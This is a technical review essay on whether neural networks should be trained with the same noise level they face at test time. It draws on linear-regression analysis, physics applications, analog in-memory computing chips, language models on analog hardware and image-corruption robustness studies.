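The table gives the errors for σ_test = 1. A model that always answers zero would have an error of 1.

| r | Error with no training noise | Error with matched training | Best σ_train | Error at best σ_train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 1.200 | 0.550 | 1.10 | 0.545 |
| 1 | 3.000 | 1.000 | 1.73 | 0.750 |

Matching the training noise to the test noise is optimal when r = 0, which corresponds to unlimited data. With r = 0.1, the best training level is slightly above the test level, but the gain over matching is less than 1%. With r = 1, the gain is substantial, and the matched model is no better than always answering zero. Scarce data therefore favour training above the test level. The additional noise compensates for the error in the fitted weight, so it helps even on clean test data, where σ_test = 0 and the best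 σ_train² is r.

Any other method of shrinking the weight could have the same effect as training noise. If training also includes a ridge penalty of strength λ, then c = 1/(1 + σ_train² + λ), and the best σ_train² falls by λ. With r = 0.1, σ_test = 1 and λ = 0.5, the best σ_train is about 0.84, below the test level. Most networks train with some regularisation besides noise, so the best noise level in one experiment may not be the best in another with different settings.

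In this example, overestimating the test noise adds less error than underestimating it by the same amount. With r = 0 and σ_test = 1, training at σ_train = 0.5 adds 0.18 to the lowest possible error, while training at 1.5 adds only 0.074. This is because the factor c falls from 0.80 to 0.50 between σ_train = 0.5 and 1, but only from 0.50 to 0.31 between 1 and 1.5.

This isn't a general rule. At σ_test = 0.5, training at zero adds 0.05 to the error and training at 1 adds 0.11, so training with too much noise is worse. For small misses, training with too little noise becomes worse once σ_test exceeds about 0.58, relative to the typical size of the input. Large misses are more lopsided, because too much training noise can at most shrink the weight to zero, which gives an error of 1, while training without noise (r = 0) gives an error of σ_test², which has no upper limit. At σ_test = 3 that error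 is 9, compared with 0.9 for matched training.

### More than one weight, more than one noise level

Real inputs have many directions, and they don't all favour the same training level. For a direction with variance v, the same calculation gives

σ_train² = σ_test² + q(1 + σ_test²/v),

where q is the label-noise variance divided by n·w², and w is now the true weight in that direction. Directions with little variance or a small true weight call for more training noise. A single σ_train has to be a compromise between them, although in this model every direction favours at least the test level.

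Kausik, Srivastava and Sonthalia (2023), in *Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift*, analysed linear regression and linear denoising in many dimensions, with separate levels for training and test noise. They assumed that the signal occupies only a few dimensions and that the number of input dimensions grows in proportion to the number of examples. The best training noise depended on the ratio of dimensions to examples. Their formulas predicted test error to within 1% in experiments with low-rank data based on real images or the kind of measurements such models are meant for. Their models train on one fixed noisy copy of each example, so they can overfit the noise. The one-weight calculation rules this out by assuming fresh noise.

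Matching can also fail for reasons unrelated to noise. González and Abu-Mostafa (2015), in *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones*, showed that training on data from a different distribution than the test data can improve test performance, whatever function the model has to learn. González Palacios (2015), in *Optimal Data Distributions in Machine Learning*, calls the best training distribution the dual distribution.

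*Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar benefit when the data are a mixture of several kinds and the training proportions differ from the test proportions. Suppose, for example, that 90% of test cases are of one kind and 10% of another, that a model learns the two separately, and that the error on each is inversely proportional to its number of training examples. Dividing the training examples 90 to 10 gives an average error proportional to 0.9/0.9 + 0.1/0.1 = 2. Dividing them 75 to 25 gives 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6, because the extra examples of the rarer kind reduce its error by more than the error on the common kind rises. Similarly, if a network will meet several noise levels in use, matching their frequencies in training may not be the best use of limited data. In a real network, though, examples at one noise level also help at others, so the proportions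 in this example shouldn't be applied directly.

The weight-noise grid from Jacobson and colleagues is more direct evidence against exact matching. Whenever the test weights were noisy, the best σ_train was higher than σ_test, and training with less noise than the test level never did better than matching it.

### Two studies from physics

Two physics studies of input noise differ on whether the training noise should match the noise expected at test. In both, researchers trained networks on simulated data to interpret noisy measurements or calculations.

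*Neural Network Analytic Continuation for Monte Carlo* (Sun and Wang, 2023) addresses a problem in quantum physics. Monte Carlo simulations, which rely on random sampling, produce a smooth curve called a correlation function. Physicists want the spectrum behind it, which shows how strongly the system responds at each frequency. Calculating the curve from the spectrum is easy, but the reverse step, called analytic continuation, is hard because very different spectra can produce almost the same curve, so a little sampling noise can completely change the answer.

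Sun and Wang generated at least 400,000 artificial spectra with one to four peaks, calculated the curve for each and added Gaussian noise. They then trained a convolutional network to predict the spectrum from a curve's 512 values. They repeated the training at four noise levels and tested every network at all four. The scores below are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far the predicted spectrum is from the true one, so lower is better.

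| | σ_test = 0.0001 | σ_test = 0.001 | σ_test = 0.003 | σ_test = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ_train = 0.0001 | 0.0137 | 0.0172 | 0.045 | 0.31 |
| σ_train = 0.001 | 0.0151 | 0.0164 | 0.0268 | 0.148 |
| σ_train = 0.003 | 0.0181 | 0.0185 | 0.0217 | 0.060 |
| σ_train = 0.01 | 0.0280 | 0.0280 | 0.0285 | 0.0350 |

The matched network scores best in every column. The scores are averages over at least ten training runs, and most of the differences are well outside the statistical error. The closest case is σ_test = 0.001, where the matched network leads the one trained at 0.0001 by only about twice the uncertainty.

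These conditions favored matching because the researchers could generate as many examples as they needed, the correct answers contained no errors, and the training and test spectra came from the same family. In the one-weight example, this corresponds to an r close to zero. The four noise levels are also at least a factor of three apart, so the experiment could not have detected a best σ_train that was, say, 10% or 20% above σ_test.

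Overestimating the noise was safer than underestimating it only when the mismatch was large. At the highest test level, the network trained with the least noise scored about nine times worse than the network trained at that level. At the lowest test level, the network trained with the most noise scored only twice as badly as the matched one. When the mismatch was small, overestimating was slightly worse. At σ_test = 0.003, training with about three times the test noise worsened the score by 32%, while training with about a third of it worsened the score by 24%.

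Sun and Wang attribute the asymmetry to a large enough high-noise training set in effect containing the low-noise examples. That can't be literally true for curves with 512 values, because noise at σ = 0.01 has a total length of about 0.23, with little variation between draws, while noise at σ = 0.0001 has a length of about 0.002. A more likely explanation is that the problem is sensitive: to recover fine detail in a spectrum, a network has to magnify tiny differences between curves. A network trained with almost no noise can learn to do this, but it will also magnify the test noise. Such networks did predict unstable peaks in the wrong places when the test noise was stronger than the training noise. A network trained with too much noise loses only a limited amount of detail.

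In real simulations, the errors vary along the curve, and errors at neighbouring points are correlated. Sun and Wang found that the training noise should reproduce both features as well as match the strength of the expected noise.

In *Neural network analysis of neutron and X-ray reflectivity data*, Greco, Starostin and colleagues (2022) studied thin films by reflecting X-rays off them at a range of angles. The curve of reflected intensity against angle depends on the film's thickness and roughness and on a measure of its density. They used 250,000 simulated curves to train a network to estimate these three properties from 109 points on a curve. To add noise of level n, they multiplied each intensity by a random number between 1 − n and 1 + n. They trained 11 networks, with n from 0 to 0.5, and tested them on 242 measured curves, using careful fits made under human supervision as the correct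 answers.

On simulated test curves, the error rose steadily with the training noise, n. The network trained without noise was almost perfect on these curves, but its error on measured curves was about 100,000 times larger. On the measured curves, the error fell until n reached 0.3 to 0.35, then rose. Choosing n from the simulated tests alone would therefore have led to n = 0, which was wrong for real measurements.

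Greco and colleagues then sorted the measured curves into four groups by how far they departed from the fitted curves, with average departures from 0.1 to 0.5. The best level of training noise barely changed from group to group, and was slightly lower for the group with the largest departures. It should have risen with the departures if matching were the rule. The researchers explain this by saying that most of the departures were systematic errors rather than random ones, such as slight misalignment of the sample or features of the film that the simulation left out, and that the training noise made the network less sensitive to them.

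The systematic errors could hide the effect of random noise. If they acted like an independent disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.3, random noise of 0.05 would bring the total standard deviation to 0.304, and random noise of 0.1 would bring it to 0.316. Doubling the random noise would therefore hardly change the best level of training noise. This doesn't explain the slight fall in the noisiest group, but that result is not very reliable, because the 242 curves came from only nine films and the researchers put the error in the human-supervised fits at 10% or more.

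Adding random noise also worked less well than correcting a known error. For one film about 690 ångströms thick, the network estimated 537 ångströms. Greco and colleagues shifted the curve sideways by 1,000 small random amounts, ran the network on each version and kept the estimate that best reproduced the measurement. That estimate was 691 ångströms, compared with 688 from the supervised fit. The shift corresponded to an error of about four thousandths of a degree in the angle of the X-rays. Adding Gaussian noise to the curve instead of shifting it worked significantly less well.

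The two results are compatible. Sun and Wang's test noise had the same form as their training noise, so it made sense to match its strength. In the reflectivity data, random noise was a small part of the difference between simulated and measured curves. The useful level of training noise therefore depended on the whole difference, and the researchers could find it only by testing on measured curves.

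### When matching fails

Even when the training and test noise have the same form, the argument for matching them holds only if there is enough data, the model is flexible enough and optimisation succeeds.

The amount of data needed depends partly on how the noise is added. If fresh noise is added at every presentation, the clean examples remain available however large σ_train is, but if the noise is already in the recorded data, a higher level destroys information. Tahmassebpur and colleagues trained each network on a single corrupted copy of the training set. In their theory of heavy corruption, the signal-to-noise ratio of the network's output is proportional to (1 − p)² times the number of examples per class. Going from p = 0.9 to p = 0.95 takes four times as many examples to make up the loss. This disadvantage of training above the test level is absent from the one-weight example, and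 it may partly explain why matching did well in their experiments.

Matched training still gives the lowest loss that a model of limited flexibility can reach, but it may no longer be best when the training loss differs from the final score. Classifiers, for example, train on a smooth loss, but users usually care about accuracy. Suppose that 75% of cases belong to a class at +1 and 25% to a class at −1, with Gaussian noise added to both. A classifier fits a straight line by squared error to labels of +1 and −1, then predicts the class from the line's sign. With unlimited data, the line crosses zero at −0.667σ_train², but the most accurate boundary is at −0.549σ_test², so the best σ_train is about 0.91 times σ_test. At σ_test = 1, this mismatch raises accuracy only from 87.2% to 87.3%. A more flexible model could learn the correct curve, which crosses zero at the best boundary, and the mismatch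 would then have no advantage.

Optimisation can fail even in simple networks. Van Leeuwen and Wemmenhove's attractor network converged more slowly the weaker the training noise was, because the stored patterns don't determine every combination of connection strengths, and only the noise moves the remaining combinations towards their final values. At the learning rate they used, the remaining distance halves about every 58 updates with training noise b = 0.05, but only about every 280 updates with b = 0.01. If training stops after a few hundred updates, a network matched to weak noise may still be far from the solution that the argument for matching assumes. With no noise at all, the network converged quickly, but its final connection strengths depended on their starting values. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, noise can also make it harder to learn which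 actions work, and some agents do better in a noisy environment after training in a quiet one.

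## What happens when the noise is inside the network?

In an analog chip, noise enters the calculation itself, so cleaning the input can't remove it. A digital chip avoids this because it stores the weights as numbers and its arithmetic is exact apart from rounding.

### Why analog chips are noisy

A digital processor can spend more time and energy moving weights out of memory than doing arithmetic with them. Analog in-memory computing avoids moving the weights by multiplying inside the memory. The chip holds a grid of cells whose conductances represent the weights, and each row receives a voltage that represents an input. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is the voltage times the conductance. The currents in each column add up to the weighted sum that a network layer needs. System studies cited in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*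 project that these chips could be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as an Nvidia A100 processor, for models that fit on the chip.

The weights are noisy because a cell never takes exactly the conductance intended for it and its conductance drifts over the following hours and days. Reading the cell adds electrical noise. These errors carry over into the activations, and the converters at the edges of the grid add more by rounding off the signals and clipping the largest ones. In one of that paper's simulations, the accuracy of ViT-B/16, an image classifier, fell from 84.5% to 37.4% one day after programming.

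Cells have a limited range of conductances, so engineers usually assign the top of the range to the largest weight. An error of 1% of the range is then an error of 1% of the largest weight, however small the weight it lands on. Doubling every weight would double the noise as well, so a network can't escape the noise by growing its weights. This is why Jacobson and colleagues scaled their noise to the largest weight in each filter. (Their printed formula scales the variance this way, not the standard deviation. Taken literally, it would let a network halve the relative noise by making its weights four times larger, so the text's description, noise as a fixed fraction of the weight magnitude, is presumably what they meant.)

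Noise that is small on this scale can be large relative to most weights. In a filter with 576 weights drawn from a bell curve, the largest is usually a little more than three standard deviations from zero, so noise at 7% of the largest weight is about 22% of a typical one.

### Training above the test level

Jacobson and colleagues trained each ResNet-18 for 200 passes through CIFAR-100, drawing new weight noise for every batch of 128 images. The table compares training without noise, training with noise matched to the test level, and training at the best of the seven noise levels they tried, from 0 to 0.08. It gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three trained models and, where there was test noise, over ten draws of that noise.

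| σ_test | No training noise | Matched | Best | σ_train of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.31 | 79.31 | 79.31 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 77.24 | 77.64 | 77.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.03 | 71.95 | 75.82 | 76.26 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 56.21 | 70.43 | 71.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.07 | 47.09 | 59.39 | 61.36 | 0.08 |

Most of the improvement comes from training with noise at all. At σ_test = 0.07, training at the test noise level adds 12.3 points, and training with more noise than that adds another 2.0. At σ_test = 0.02, the extra noise adds a negligible 0.01. When the weights are clean at test time, the network trained without noise does best.

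At σ_test = 0.07, the standard deviation of accuracy was almost 3 points between draws of test noise and 0.9 or less between trained models. If the 30 measurements behind each entry are independent, the 2.0-point lead has a standard error of about 0.7, so it is probably real. The 0.6-point lead at σ_test = 0.05 has a standard error of 0.3 and is less convincing, especially since picking the best of several training levels tends to exaggerate its lead. The best training level for σ_test = 0.07 may also be above 0.08, the strongest constant noise in the comparison.

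For each network, the researchers kept the version from training that scored highest on the noisy test data. This inflates the scores, but it probably doesn't explain the result, because it should favour networks trained with weak noise, whose accuracy on that data peaked early and then declined. Networks trained with strong noise kept improving until they levelled off.

The results on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, are stronger evidence. Training at a noise level of 0.08 gave the best test accuracy of any constant level at all four test levels from 0.02 to 0.05. At σ_test = 0.05 it scored 54.3%, against 48.5% for matched training. On the training images with the same noise, the matched network did better, with 78.8% against 68.5%. The stronger noise therefore improved test accuracy by reducing overfitting, as one would expect when data are scarce.

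Matching the shape of the training noise to that of the test noise made little difference. When the test noise followed a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values than a Gaussian, the best network trained on Laplace noise scored 68.3% at the strongest test level, and the best trained on Gaussian noise scored 68.0%. The paper concludes that training above the test level was best in all these tests too. Its results can't show this for Laplace training noise at the strongest test level, because the experiments included no Laplace training noise above that level.

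### What the bound can and cannot show

The theoretical case for exceeding the test level rests on a PAC-Bayes bound. Bounds of this type limit, with high probability, how badly a network with randomly perturbed weights can do on new data, given how it does on the training data. Let L_S be the loss on n training examples, L_D the expected loss on new data, and k the number of weights. An existing bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

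average of L_D(w + ε) ≤ average of L_S(w + ε) + h,

where both averages are over Gaussian noise ε of strength σ and

h = √{[¼k log(1 + |w|²/(kσ²)) + ¼ + log(n/δ) + 2 log(6n + 3k)] / (n − 1)}.

Jacobson and colleagues added that, if the loss surface curves upwards on average, stronger noise means a higher loss as long as the noise is small. The loss at σ_test is therefore lower than the loss at any larger σ_train, so an upper bound on the loss at σ_train also applies to the loss at σ_test. The resulting inequality has σ_test on the left and σ_train on the right. Since h shrinks as σ_train rises, the right-hand side may be lowest when σ_train is above σ_test.

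But the training noise level that minimizes the bound may not minimize the loss itself, particularly when the bound is very high. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images. With noise at 22% of a typical weight, h is about 13, whereas guessing at random among 100 classes gives a cross-entropy of only 4.6. The bound is too loose to identify the best σ_train. It also doesn't cover training with less noise than at test time, so it can't show that training this way is worse. The bound gave the researchers a reason to try stronger noise, but the evidence that stronger noise works comes from the measurements.

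### A worst-case alternative

Random noise is not the only way to find weights that tolerate errors. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, uses a deliberately bad perturbation. At each update it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there and applies that gradient to the original weights. It therefore aims at a low value of the worst loss nearby,

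max L_S(w + ε) over all |ε| ≤ ρ,

whereas noise training lowers the average loss nearby.

SAM was better when the test noise was weak. On clean weights it reached 81.2%, almost two points above ordinary training, and at σ_test = 0.02 it scored 79.1%, against 77.7% for the best noise training. But noise training led by 4.5 points at 0.05 and by almost 8 at 0.07. The researchers also compared the two methods at 0.02 and 0.07 in other networks of various depths and widths, and found the same reversal in every one.

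The best value of ρ stayed at 0.2 or 0.3 even as test noise increased. At ρ = 0.8, accuracy fell to 72.3% on clean weights and 19.0% at σ_test = 0.07. The paper attributes this drop to vanishing gradients. A strong perturbation pushes the weights towards flat parts of the loss surface, where the gradient is small, and training can stall before it finds a low loss. The problem is worse for SAM than for random noise because SAM's perturbations always point in a steep direction.

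The problem was worst early in training, when the gradients were smallest and the learning rate was highest, so Jacobson and colleagues started with no perturbation and increased it gradually. In their better noise schedule, which they call quadratic, the variance grows with the square of time, so the standard deviation rises linearly to its maximum and then stays there. The table gives the best accuracy for each method.

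| | σ_test = 0.02 | σ_test = 0.03 | σ_test = 0.05 | σ_test = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise | 77.65 | 76.26 | 71.04 | 61.36 |
| Ramped noise | 78.26 | 77.00 | 72.43 | 65.27 |
| Constant SAM | 79.12 | 76.82 | 66.51 | 53.61 |
| Ramped SAM | 79.49 | 77.61 | 68.11 | 60.24 |

For σ_test = 0.07, the best schedule reached a peak of 0.10 a little over halfway through training. Peaks of 0.08 and 0.12 did worse by two to three points, so with a ramp the best level does have noise levels tested on both sides of it, and it is about 40% above the test level. Roughly half of the improvement over constant noise came from the ramp itself, since ramping up to 0.08 scored 63.3%, and the rest came from the higher peak that the ramp made tolerable. (The paper's search over schedules lists the winning score as 65.57, not 65.27, with identical error bars, so one of the two is probably a misprint.)

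The size of the benefit depended on the network. At the same test level, ramping the noise raised ResNet-50 from 64.9% to 69.4%, but raised a wide network, WRN-16-10, only from 66.2% to 67.2%. The researchers attribute the difference to the wide network's smoother loss surface, which leaves less for ramping to improve.

### Simulated hardware

Gaussian noise of equal strength on every weight is a simplification, so Jacobson and colleagues also simulated two real memory technologies, whose errors depend on the value being stored. On resistive memory, which has large errors, ordinary training scored 65.6%, SAM up to 68.4%, constant noise up to 74.0% and ramped noise 74.3%. On SONOS flash memory, whose errors are about a tenth as large, ordinary training scored 79.3% and SAM with a ramp 80.8%. All four networks trained with noise scored slightly lower than ordinary training on SONOS, between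 77.2% and 78.9%, so a chip with small errors may not need noise training. This result contradicts the paper's claim that noise training, like SAM, improved on ordinary training on the simulated hardware.

Hardware-aware training uses noise that imitates the errors of a particular chip. The noise is added during the forward pass, when the network calculates its answer, so that the weights adapt to it. This works, but it needs training data and a lot of computation. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* gets much of the same benefit without retraining by reducing the largest weights relative to the rest. Before the weights are programmed onto the chip, the method multiplies their matrices by fixed rotations, which spread large weights over many cells. Digital circuits reverse the effect afterwards, so the network computes the same function,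 but the ratio of the largest weight to a typical one falls by a factor of 2.5 in ViT-B/16. The method also subtracts the average input beforehand and adds its contribution back digitally.

The paper compares this with hardware-aware training results that Rasch and colleagues published in 2023. For ResNet-50 on simulated phase-change memory, ImageNet accuracy was 61.3% with no countermeasure, 74.7% with hardware-aware training and 73.7% with the rotations. On resistive memory, the figures were 58.1%, 72.4% and 72.8%. The rotations therefore provide much of the benefit of noise training on such chips without training any weights. This also means the best σ_train for a chip may change once engineers improve how it stores the weights.

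### From weight noise to activation noise

Noise in a layer's weights becomes noise in its outputs when the layer multiplies the weights by its input. If every weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, an input x produces an error in each output with standard deviation σ|x|. Leblanc and colleagues added noise of that size directly to the layer's outputs, which gave each example in a batch its own weight noise with little extra computation. The best test error on CIFAR-100 was 62.4% with separate noise for each example, compared with 65.1% when the whole batch shared one draw.

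Compared with adding equal noise to every weight, scaling the noise by each weight's average squared gradient lowered the error only slightly, to 62.1%, and scaling it by the inverse raised the error to 64.6%. The error without noise was 69.9%, so equal noise achieved about 96% of the largest improvement. The more elaborate versions also had no consistent advantage on two text classification tasks.

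These errors were measured on clean weights, so they don't show which noise would be best for an analog chip. They also seem to conflict with Jacobson and colleagues' finding that noise slightly reduced clean accuracy on the same dataset. The results probably differ because Leblanc and colleagues used a small network that got most of the test images wrong. The ResNet-18 was much more accurate, and its training already included random cropping and flipping, a penalty on large weights and softened labels, so there was probably less overfitting left for the noise to reduce.

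The two basic forms of activation noise are additive and multiplicative. Additive noise has the same strength whatever the signal. Multiplicative noise multiplies each value by a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, so its strength is proportional to the signal. *Noisy Computations during Inference* (Qin and Vucinic, 2018) measured the effect of both by training networks at 11 noise levels from 0 to 1 and testing each network at all 11.

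For handwritten digits (MNIST), the best training level was often above the test level. At a test level of 0.2, for example, it was 0.4 for additive noise and 0.5 for multiplicative noise. Many of these differences are fractions of a percentage point, though. The results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, are more informative because the network found the task harder. With multiplicative noise, the results were:

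| σ_test | No training noise | Best | σ_train of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.5% | 92.8% | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 91.9% | 92.4% | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 78.7% | 85.6% | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 60.4% | 75.7% | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 29.9% | 66.9% | 1.0 |

Networks trained at the test noise level performed best at every level listed. The levels were 0.1 apart, so the comparison could have missed a best training level slightly above the test level, and at 1.0 there was no stronger training noise to compare. Even so, the result is evidence against a general rule that networks should train above the test level. Scarcity of data doesn't easily explain the difference from Jacobson and colleagues. CIFAR-10 has ten times as many images per class as CIFAR-100, but Qin and Vucinic didn't enlarge the training set with cropped or flipped copies. The two experiments also differ in the network and in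 where the noise enters, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

Qin and Vucinic also ran each noisy network 20 times on every image and took a majority vote. At σ_test = 1.0, this raised the accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66.9% to 89.1%. Voting also moved the best training noise level below the test noise level, to 0.3 for σ_test = 0.6 and to 0.8 for σ_test = 1.0. This makes sense, because voting cancels much of the noise and the network only needs to tolerate the rest. However, voting can't cancel programming errors, since they are the same in every run on a given chip.

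### How networks get around the noise

A network can reduce the effect of fixed-size additive noise by growing its weights, but this doesn't work if the noise scales with the largest weight. In *Walking Noise*, Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022) added noise to one layer at a time, in both training and testing. They measured robustness by the midpoint noise level, where accuracy has fallen halfway from its maximum to its minimum, which is usually chance level.

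Training with additive noise made the networks much more robust, and in some of them the weights grew very large. In LeNet-5, a small image classifier, the average weight in the noisy layer was 13 to 51 times as large as when the weights were limited to between −1 and 1. Larger weights produce larger signals, so noise of a fixed size matters less. Limiting the weights removed part of the gain in robustness.

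This happened only with batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations to a standard mean and spread. Without it, the ratio was between 0.6 and 1.7. With batch normalisation, the weights can grow with almost no penalty, because it shrinks the enlarged signal back to its usual size before the next layer, and shrinks the noise along with it. On a physical chip, the weights would soon reach the end of the conductance range, so a network that relied on this growth would be less robust there than in simulation. To prevent this, Qin and Vucinic fixed the scale of the normalised signals in their tests of additive noise.

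Increasing the weights doesn't help against multiplicative noise, because the noise grows with the signal. Yet some networks with batch normalisation lost no more than ten percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 under multiplicative noise in one layer with a standard deviation of 10¹⁰. Borras and colleagues found that the activations in such a layer had split into two groups, one near zero and one far from it, so the network had in effect learned a binary code. Zero times any number is still zero, so the next layer can still distinguish "zero" from "not zero" however large the multiplier is.

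To check this, they replaced the values after the noisy layer of a trained MNIST network with the average of their group. Accuracy hardly changed, so the exact values within a group carried almost no information. The trick failed in the last layers, worked only sporadically without batch normalisation, and gave no such protection when every layer was noisy. In that case, the midpoint noise level was always below 1. Real chips also have some additive noise, which would blur the zeros that the code depends on.

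### Noise compared with quantisation

Analog chips convert signals to a small number of digital levels, so their networks have to tolerate rounding as well as noise. Quantisation-aware training prepares a network for this by rounding the weights and activations during training. In *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations*, Wang, Borras and colleagues tested whether this training also protects against noise added to the activations. The table gives midpoint noise levels for three classifiers on CIFAR-10.

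| | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.286 | 2.59 |
| VGG-11 | 0.154 | 2.957 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.494 | 3.023 |

Quantisation helped much less. For ResNet-18, the best 4-bit version had a midpoint of 0.665 and lost only half a point of clean accuracy. For VGG-11, 8-bit values raised the midpoint to 0.222 but lowered clean accuracy by 11 points, and slightly coarser rounding made the network fail completely. Adapting the rounding steps to each group of activations preserved clean accuracy but made every network less robust than one without quantisation. Combining quantisation with noise training scored slightly lower on robustness than noise training alone, at 2.77 for ResNet-18.

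The comparison is uneven because quantisation-aware training produced one network for all test levels, while noise training produced a new one for each, always with σ_train = σ_test. This is fair for a chip whose noise the designer knows in advance, but it doesn't measure how well one noise-trained network performs when the level changes. Some of the gain may also come from larger signals, because the noise had a fixed size. Wang and colleagues conclude that training conditions should match the noise expected in use. They found matched noise far better than none, but they didn't try other levels, so their results don't show that matching is best.

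### Language models on analog chips

Large language models are attractive candidates for analog chips because they have so many weights to move, but they are vulnerable for the reasons given above. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* simulated Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, on resistive memory. Its score on a set of four benchmarks fell from 74.4% in digital form to 27.0% one day after programming. The rotations and the other adjustments restored it to 72.2%.

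In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) instead used hardware-aware training to adapt Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B to analog noise and limited precision. The adapted models performed comparably to digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, but training took billions of tokens (words or parts of words). In a reproduction of their setting, the rotation method scored 78.4% on Phi-3-mini, close to the 79.7% from hardware-aware training and above the unmodified model's 72.9%. Hardware-aware training had a clearer advantage on the smaller Llama model, scoring 45.5% against 42.8%.

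Retraining only a small part of the model takes less computation. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) adapts pretrained language models this way, without hardware-aware retraining of the whole network. How useful this is may depend on which parts are most sensitive to noise. In *Attention Under Attack*, Rahman and Qian found that the most sensitive layers were those that compute queries, keys and values, which a language model uses to decide which earlier words matter. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) points out that earlier analog work on language models, including the retraining by Büchel and colleagues, covered models of only about 1 to 3 billion parameters.

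Measurements on physical chips are rarer than simulations. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) ran the main matrix multiplications of two models with about 8 billion parameters on a cluster of 16 analog chips and did the rest digitally. Neither model had trained with noise. The accuracy of Llama-3-8B, which writes one token after another, fell from 74.8% to 51.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The accuracy of LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, fell only from 70.2% to 62.8%. A diffusion language model starts from masked text and fills it in over many rounds, so it can leave an uncertain word masked until it has filled in more of the context. Llama has to settle each token as it writes it, and a wrong token then affects everything that follows.

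Feng and colleagues tested whether the many rounds averaged out the noise, as voting does. In simulation, drawing new weight noise for every round had no consistent advantage over keeping one fixed set of errors. Delaying the decision did help. When they forced a small diffusion model to finalize a token in the first round, 85% of the later text differed from what it should have been, compared with 30% when they waited until round 8. More rounds also made the 8-billion-parameter model, LLaDA, more robust. With 512 rounds instead of 256, it scored 71.2% on the chips against 74.1% in digital form, but each answer took twice the time and energy.

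## Does robustness to one kind of noise carry over to other kinds?

The maker of an analog chip can measure the chip's noise before training a network to run on it. Damage to camera images is harder to predict, since it may come from sensor noise, blur, fog or heavy compression. Nobody can train on every kind of damage, so it matters whether training on one kind helps with the rest. Two well-known experiments seem to have produced opposite results.

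### Two results that seem to conflict

Geirhos and colleagues sorted part of ImageNet into 16 everyday classes so that people could take the same test as the networks. They then trained several networks, almost identical to ResNet-50, from scratch, each on a different distortion. Each network beat people on the distortion it was trained on, although people saw each image for only a fifth of a second. But the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored close to chance (6.25%) on uniform noise, and vice versa, even though the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

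Training on more kinds of distortion hardly helped networks handle a kind they had not seen. Two further networks were each trained on every distortion except one, which was uniform noise for one network and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both did well on the eight distortions they had seen but reached only 11 to 14% accuracy on the missing one, compared with over 70% for a network trained on it.

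Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise added to half of the images in each batch. The table shows its accuracy (%) on each corruption, averaged over the five severities. The last column is for a network trained with σ_train drawn separately for each image from the five Gaussian noise levels in ImageNet-C.

| | No noise | σ_train = 0.5 | σ_train from 0.08 to 0.38 |
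|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.1 |
| All 15 corruptions | 39.2 | 49.4 | 49.2 |
| The 12 corruptions other than noise | 42.3 | 47.1 | 45.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 58 | 67 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 57 | 64 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 47 | 43 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 62 | 60 |
| Snow | 33 | 35 | 34 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 | 45 |
| Low contrast | 39 | 39 | 41 |

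With σ_train = 0.5, accuracy rose on nine of the 12 corruptions that are not noise, stayed the same on two and fell slightly on fog. Clean accuracy hardly changed.

### What could explain the difference

Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues used much stronger noise. Strength does matter. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with two ranges of Gaussian noise and tested it on a corrupted version of that dataset. Average accuracy was 76.3% without training noise. It rose to 81.2% with σ_train up to 0.1 but fell below the no-noise result, to 74.7%, with σ_train up to 0.4.

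The two ImageNet experiments differ less clearly in noise strength. For salt-and-pepper noise, Geirhos and colleagues drew the share of corrupted pixels from eight values between 0 and 95%, with an average of 44%. Turning a mid-grey pixel black or white changes it by 0.5, so the root-mean-square change is about 0.5 × √0.44, or 0.33. The noise of Rusak and colleagues at σ = 0.5 had an average length of about 135 after clipping, which is a root-mean-square change of 0.35 per value. By this measure the two noises were about equally strong on average, although the most corrupted images in the earlier experiment kept only 5% of their pixels. The uniform-noise images of Geirhos and colleagues were also grey and had only 30% of the original contrast, which makes noise of a given size more damaging.

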